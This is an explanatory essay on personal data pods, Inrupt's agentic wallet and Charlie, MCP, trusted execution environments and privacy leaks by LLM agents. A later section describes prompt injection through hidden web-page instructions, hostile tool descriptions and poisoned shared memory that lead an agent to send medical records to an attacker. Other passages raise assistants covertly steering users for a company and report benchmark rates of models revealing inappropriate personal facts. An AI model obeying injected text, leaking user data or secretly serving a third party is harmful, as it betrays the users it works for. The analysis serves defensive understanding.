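Data that nobody can see in one place is also harder to clean. A central developer can search for duplicates or impossible ages, but a federated coordinator receives only updates and has to trust the owners to check their own records. *Extending FAIR Principles with Observability for Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a dashboard that shows each participant quality scores for the others' data without revealing the data itself. Participants can more easily tell from a score that a dataset is poorly documented than that Ana has lied about smoking.

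### Removing one person from a model

Ottenheimer told Datanami that removing something from Amazon's AI is like getting spilled ink out of water. He said the company would have to start over, and that it won't do so at that scale. If developers design the system around pods, he said, starting over is easy.

He is right about a small model that serves one person. In Spadea and colleagues' design, Ana's device runs a language model whose main part stays fixed, and training changes only a small set of added numbers, called adapters. If she wants her assistant to forget her divorce, she can delete the records of it and the adapters, then train new adapters on the remaining records. The fixed part doesn't change, so anything about her that its developer included in the original training stays there.

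A shared model is much harder to correct. The three pods that sent 2, 4 and 9 gave an average of 5. If the third owner then withdraws, the average of the other two is 3, so a coordinator that kept the separate updates can easily correct the first round. But the remaining pods started the second round from 5. If each moves the value halfway towards its own, they send back 3.5 and 4.5, and the new average is 4. Had they started from 3, the average would have stayed at 3, so the third owner's data still raises the result by 1 after she has withdrawn.

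In this example her influence halves with every further round. Nobody can count on that in a large neural network, where each number affects how training changes the others. The sure way to remove her influence is to go back to the model from before she joined and repeat every later round without her. A company with all the data in one place can do this by itself, at great expense. A federated coordinator needs the other pods to take part again, and some will be offline or will have withdrawn too. With a million pods, withdrawals would be almost constant.

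Withdrawing access to a pod doesn't give its owner the power to demand any of this. As *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) points out, federated learning leaves the data on people's devices, but a central organisation typically keeps the combined model. The third owner can refuse to contribute to the next round, but the coordinator decides whether to repeat the earlier rounds.

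## AI agents and protected hardware

The company behind Ana's AI assistant, like the coordinator of a shared model, may not want what she wants. In August 2023 Ottenheimer worried that such an assistant would be a "double agent", supposedly working for its user while also working for the company that made it. He asked what it would do "with and to" people's data, and why anyone should trust it not to alter or misrepresent their answers.

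The company might learn too much about Ana, or the assistant might use what it knows to serve someone else, for instance by recommending a hotel that pays commission. In *Re: Slides on technical implications for EU AI Act*, a reply to Ottenheimer on a W3C mailing list, Dave Raggett (2025) warned that companies could steer personal agents towards particular brands. Pod permissions can limit what the company learns, but they do much less to prevent biased recommendations. Schneier (2025) argues in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* that an AI can't easily manipulate people who control their own data store, because they can see and correct the data it uses. But Ana could check every record the assistant read and still not know why it put one hotel first.

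### Between the agent and the data

Most assistants need a connection to a person's files before they can use them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI systems to data sources and tools, saves developers from writing a separate connection for every service. Each service runs an MCP server, a program that lists the operations it offers, such as searching files or sending a message. When Ana asks for her tax forms, the AI model picks an operation, the assistant sends the request, and the server carries it out and returns the result for the model to read.

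In May 2025, Ottenheimer complained that MCP's authentication at the time made users hand over everything just to give an agent one Google Drive folder. In December, he and Schneier compared this to giving someone your entire key ring when they ask to borrow your car. Their complaint applies more to vendors' ready-made connections than to MCP itself. They accept that a business can write its own MCP server that exposes less data, but say that doing so is expensive to build and maintain.

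Inrupt's alternative, the Agentic Wallet, lets AI agents read a pod under the owner's permissions. Ottenheimer said his colleagues had connected Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to a prototype MCP server for pods. A user could tell Claude to move her tax forms from her email into her pod, or ask it who could see her car rental receipt. She could also tell it to share her driving licence with the rental agency for 48 hours, and Claude would issue the access grant.

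Ottenheimer and Schneier later gave the agent its own identity, so that the log separates its actions from the customer's and the server can apply stricter rules to it. In their example, a customer asks the agent in her bank's app to assess her for a loan. The agent requests an access grant for the records it needs, and she approves or refuses on her phone.

The bank's version is safer than the prototype because the customer approves each request outside the conversation with the agent. An agent that can grant access itself might misunderstand her and open the pod to the wrong party, unless it has to ask her first.

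They also promise that an agent could see just three months of transactions. A grant for a whole file can't set that limit if the file covers ten years. In January, Inrupt's *ESS Version 2.7 Enhances Enterprise-Grade Sharing Controls* (2026) announced a more precise way to share data in JSON, a common file format.

The wallet can also store what agents learn. Ottenheimer points out that each AI company's memory features are tied to that company, so a person who changes assistants has to start again. If the first assistant saves its notes in her pod, the second can continue from them. This is a good extension of his argument about captive data, and portable memory would be useful even if pods did nothing to prevent misuse.

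### Who is the customer?

Inrupt sells all this to businesses. Ottenheimer and Schneier warn them that if their customers' financial insights are stored in ChatGPT's memory, the AI company will come between them and their customers. They recommend keeping the data in "infrastructure you control", where "you" means the business. Ana's data would stay with her bank instead of going to the AI company.

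Inrupt added the MCP server to its product in May 2026. Devendran (2026) writes in *ESS Version 3.0* that an outside agent needs an access grant from the consumer before it can read her data. But Inrupt designed the server for agents that a company builds into its own applications, not for off-the-shelf assistants, so that the company controls which agents connect. Ana's bank might therefore block an assistant that she has approved.

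Inrupt's best-known trial was with Visa. In April, Inrupt's chief executive, John Bruce (2025), reported in *Standards for Agentic Commerce* that a proof of concept had succeeded and that the companies were setting up a test environment inside Visa for merchants, banks and AI developers. He quoted Visa's product chief as saying "We believe in their vision", but didn't say what the trial had measured or how many people had taken part.

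Visa has since continued to work on payments by AI agents. In October, Visa (2025) announced a protocol, developed with the internet company Cloudflare, that helps merchants tell trustworthy agents from malicious bots. By December it had more than 100 partners, over 30 of them building in its test environment, according to TechInformed's *Visa opens one integration for AI agent payments*. In April, Visa (2026) introduced a product that connects businesses to several agent payment systems at once. The pilot partners listed in The Paypers' *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce Connect for agentic payments* include Amazon's cloud business but not Inrupt. The list is incomplete, so Inrupt may still be involved, but the 2025 trial has not visibly led to a Visa product that uses pods.

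Charlie, Inrupt's own assistant, has been slow to arrive too. Bruce (2025), in *Why Agentic Wallets™?*, traces Charlie to an essay that Berners-Lee wrote eight years earlier about an AI that works for its user. After Web Summit in 2025, Inrupt announced that this vision was "here now". By June 2026 Inrupt was instead writing that "Charlie is coming", in *Charlie Makes an Appearance* (2026). The public can't use it yet, and Inrupt's *Meet Charlie* invites organisations to become release partners. In early December 2026 the top posts on Inrupt's blog were still from May and July.

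Inrupt describes Charlie as a layer between a person's vault and any large language model (LLM). Charlie selects the data relevant to a question, removes anything that identifies the person, and slightly changes the rest before sending it. According to Inrupt's *The feature that makes Charlie “the most interesting thing in tech”* (2026), the journalist Nicholas Thompson was delighted by the idea of feeding false data to an LLM and described it as a trade-off between accuracy and privacy.

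This is in tension with Ottenheimer's view that trustworthy AI depends on accurate data. A slightly wrong salary does little harm in a question about budgeting. But suppose a doctor would halve a drug's dose if a kidney test result were below 30. If Charlie changes Ana's result from 29 to 31, the LLM recommends the full dose.

Charlie also brings back the double agent problem. Inrupt tells the public that Charlie is "entirely on your side", but Bruce (2026), in *Charlie*, told bankers that it works for "Both the bank and the consumer." The bank gets a new channel to its customers and the right to ask them for more data. If Ana asks whether to move her mortgage to a cheaper lender, Charlie can't serve both her and the bank. It might still answer honestly, but Ottenheimer's original worry about the AI company now applies to the bank.

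### A health query in six steps

Ottenheimer's own design protects data from the AI company without making the data less accurate. Ordinary encryption protects Ana's records while they are stored or sent over the internet, but the AI service has to decrypt them before a model can process them, and whoever runs the machine could then read them too. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area that prevents most of this exposure. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a TEE encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when it is needed for a computation, which protects the data even if the operating system is compromised.

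Ottenheimer promoted this approach in a white paper, *Building Trustworthy, Hyper-personal AI Systems*, and set out the steps in slides for the Solid Symposium, *Privacy Preserving Solid LLMs* (2025). His design relies on remote attestation, a cryptographic check that a distant machine has the expected hardware and runs the expected software. The machine's processor computes a code from the software and signs it with a key that belongs to the chip. If anyone altered the software, the code would change. The computer doing the checking compares this code with the one for the published software. It also sends a fresh random number for the processor to sign, so an attacker can't reuse an old answer.

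Suppose Ana asks whether her new antidepressant could explain her palpitations.

1. Her app checks the attestation of the TEE that runs her pod's server.
2. The app and the server open an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE, so the host can carry the traffic but not read it.
3. The pod server's TEE checks the attestation of a second TEE, which runs the AI model.
4. The two TEEs exchange encryption keys.
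5. The server sends the question and the records that Ana has agreed to share, and the model processes them inside the second TEE.
6. The answer returns to Ana through the protected channel.

What Ottenheimer calls the integrated deployment supports all six steps. It runs both the pod server and the connection to the AI in protected containers on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In the external deployment, the pod server runs on ordinary machines and sends encrypted requests to Privatemode, a service that runs AI models in TEEs. This requires less of the host, but Ana's app has no TEE to check in step 1, and the server handles her records before encrypting them for the AI. She therefore still has to trust the host of her pod, although she is protected from the AI service.

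Ottenheimer acknowledged several limits as of March 2025. Memory encryption reduced performance by 15 to 20 percent in tests, more than vendors claimed. The Nvidia H100 graphics chip he used could hold a model of at most about 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At one byte each, those fill 70 of the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory. Azure's attestation service needed another company's software to fill gaps. He also wanted the encryption keys managed independently of the cloud provider.

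Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have eased the limits on speed and size. They have more memory and can protect a model spread over several chips, and Nvidia says they run almost as fast with encryption as without it. A bigger obstacle now is that the developer of a closed model has to agree to run it in a TEE. Charlie avoids this problem by working with any LLM, but it alters the data. Raggett suggested a third option, running small models on people's own devices.

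Since Ottenheimer's talk, attestation has become less reliable against anyone who can physically reach the machine. In 2025, several research teams placed cheap devices between a server's processor and its memory, and some teams recovered keys used to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker could make an unprotected machine pass the checks in steps 1 and 3. Someone working in the data centre could install such a device, but a remote hacker couldn't.

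Knowing whose building the machine is in would help Ana's app, but attestation doesn't always show this. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that for two major types of TEE, Google Cloud's attestation had no real endorsement from Google as the operator. So Inrupt's *Agentic Wallets* goes too far in promising that "even infrastructure providers can't access raw information". A TEE stops an administrator from casually reading Ana's records, but she still has to trust whoever guards the building.

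### When a permitted agent misbehaves

Ottenheimer never thought protected hardware was enough by itself. In his email to Raggett on 13 March 2025, he wrote that a TEE "doesn't solve every challenge (integrity error, model bias, etc.)". This is a large concession because he thinks AI security depends on integrity.

Permissions don't guarantee that an agent will behave well either. On 9 December 2025, Ottenheimer and Schneier told businesses that an agent "can't do anything the user hasn't explicitly permitted". Three days later, Schneier wrote in his own essay that no current AI system was "even close" to being both discreet and trustworthy with personal data. His essay is the better guide, because an agent that Ana allows to read her heart records and send email can email the records to the wrong person without breaking any rule that the pod's server enforces.

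An attacker can cause this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read. Suppose a web page about palpitations contains invisible instructions for AI agents to send the reader's medical records to an attacker's address. The model receives Ana's question and the web page as one stream of text. Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, argue that LLMs have no mechanism for marking which parts of that text carry authority, and that the problem may be unsolvable with today's models. With MCP, an attacker can also put hostile instructions in a tool's description.

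The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. In flyingpenguin's *Solid TEE is the Antidote to Simon’s Lethal AI Trifecta*, Ottenheimer argues that people who install MCP servers shouldn't have to configure everything perfectly to be safe. He is right, but "antidote" is too strong. Solid can reduce the private data an agent can reach, so an agent that can open only the cardiac folder can't leak Ana's tax returns. The TEE keeps the machine's operator out, but it would still run an agent that had been misled. Neither stops the agent from reading a hostile web page or sending email.

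Sharing one memory between agents could spread an attack. If Ana's agent saves the attacker's instruction in her pod as a note about her preferences, the next agent will read it too.

Models also reveal private information when nobody is attacking them. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that store details of a user's life maintain contextual integrity. Schneier highlighted the test in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) as part of his thinking about AI and integrity.

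The researchers invented ten people, with an average of 147 facts each about their health, money, relationships and other parts of their lives. They gave a model all the facts about one person and asked it to write a message for a task, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord. Each person had about 46 tasks, and on average 7 facts were necessary for a task and 84 were inappropriate to share. GPT-5 labeled the facts by answering as three people with different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers counted only the facts that got the same label all three times. Another AI model then checked what each message had revealed.

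In the table, the violation rate is the share of facts that a model revealed where it shouldn't have in at least one of five attempts at a task. Completeness is the share of necessary facts that it included.

| Model | Violation rate (%) | Completeness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.82 | 43.95 |
| GPT-5 | 25.08 | 56.61 |
| o3 | 38.51 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.43 | 53.99 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.44 | 59.07 |
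| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.35 | 52.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.94 | 46.56 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.14 | 57.63 |

One message to a landlord mentioned the tenant's suspended nursing licence. Llama 3.3 70B, which Ottenheimer's slides offered inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), revealed 44 percent of the facts at some point.

These rates measure violations over many messages rather than in a typical one. GPT-5's rate was 0.1 percent after one task, 9.6 percent after 40, and 25.1 percent when it tried each of the 40 tasks five times. Even if a fact has only a one in a thousand chance of appearing in each message, independently of the others, the chance that it appears at least once in 200 messages is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. Telling GPT-5 to be more careful reduced the violations but also made it leave out facts the recipient needed.

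The test gives Ottenheimer some support by suggesting that agents should see less data. When Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of necessary facts the same and added inappropriate ones, violations rose steadily and completeness didn't improve. A pod that withheld irrelevant records should therefore prevent some leaks. An agent with access to everything in Ana's wallet would see inappropriate facts along with the necessary ones, much as the models in the test did.

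Folder permissions would still miss many of the mistakes. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7 percent of the necessary financial facts, but its violation rate for unnecessary financial facts was 14.3 percent. Permission to access Ana's finance folder would let an agent share both kinds of fact.

The people in the test were invented, and the models, all from 2025 or earlier, wrote single messages without using tools. But the problem persists in newer models. *PiSAs* (2026), which tested agents serving several users at once and included GPT-5.6, found that one class of private details reached users who shouldn't have seen them 15.1 percent of the time on average.

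Training can greatly reduce privacy violations. *It Takes Two* (2026) used the CIMemories test on a small Qwen model, whose violation rate reached about 26 percent after 48 tasks. With a new training method, the rate stayed below 5 percent. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it share sensitive memories where they don't belong. So an assistant that was discreet when Ana gave it access may become less discreet after an update.

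If attestation covers the model as well as the software around it, Ana's app could refuse to send her records to any version that hasn't passed a test like CIMemories. Someone she trusts would have to rerun the test after every update.
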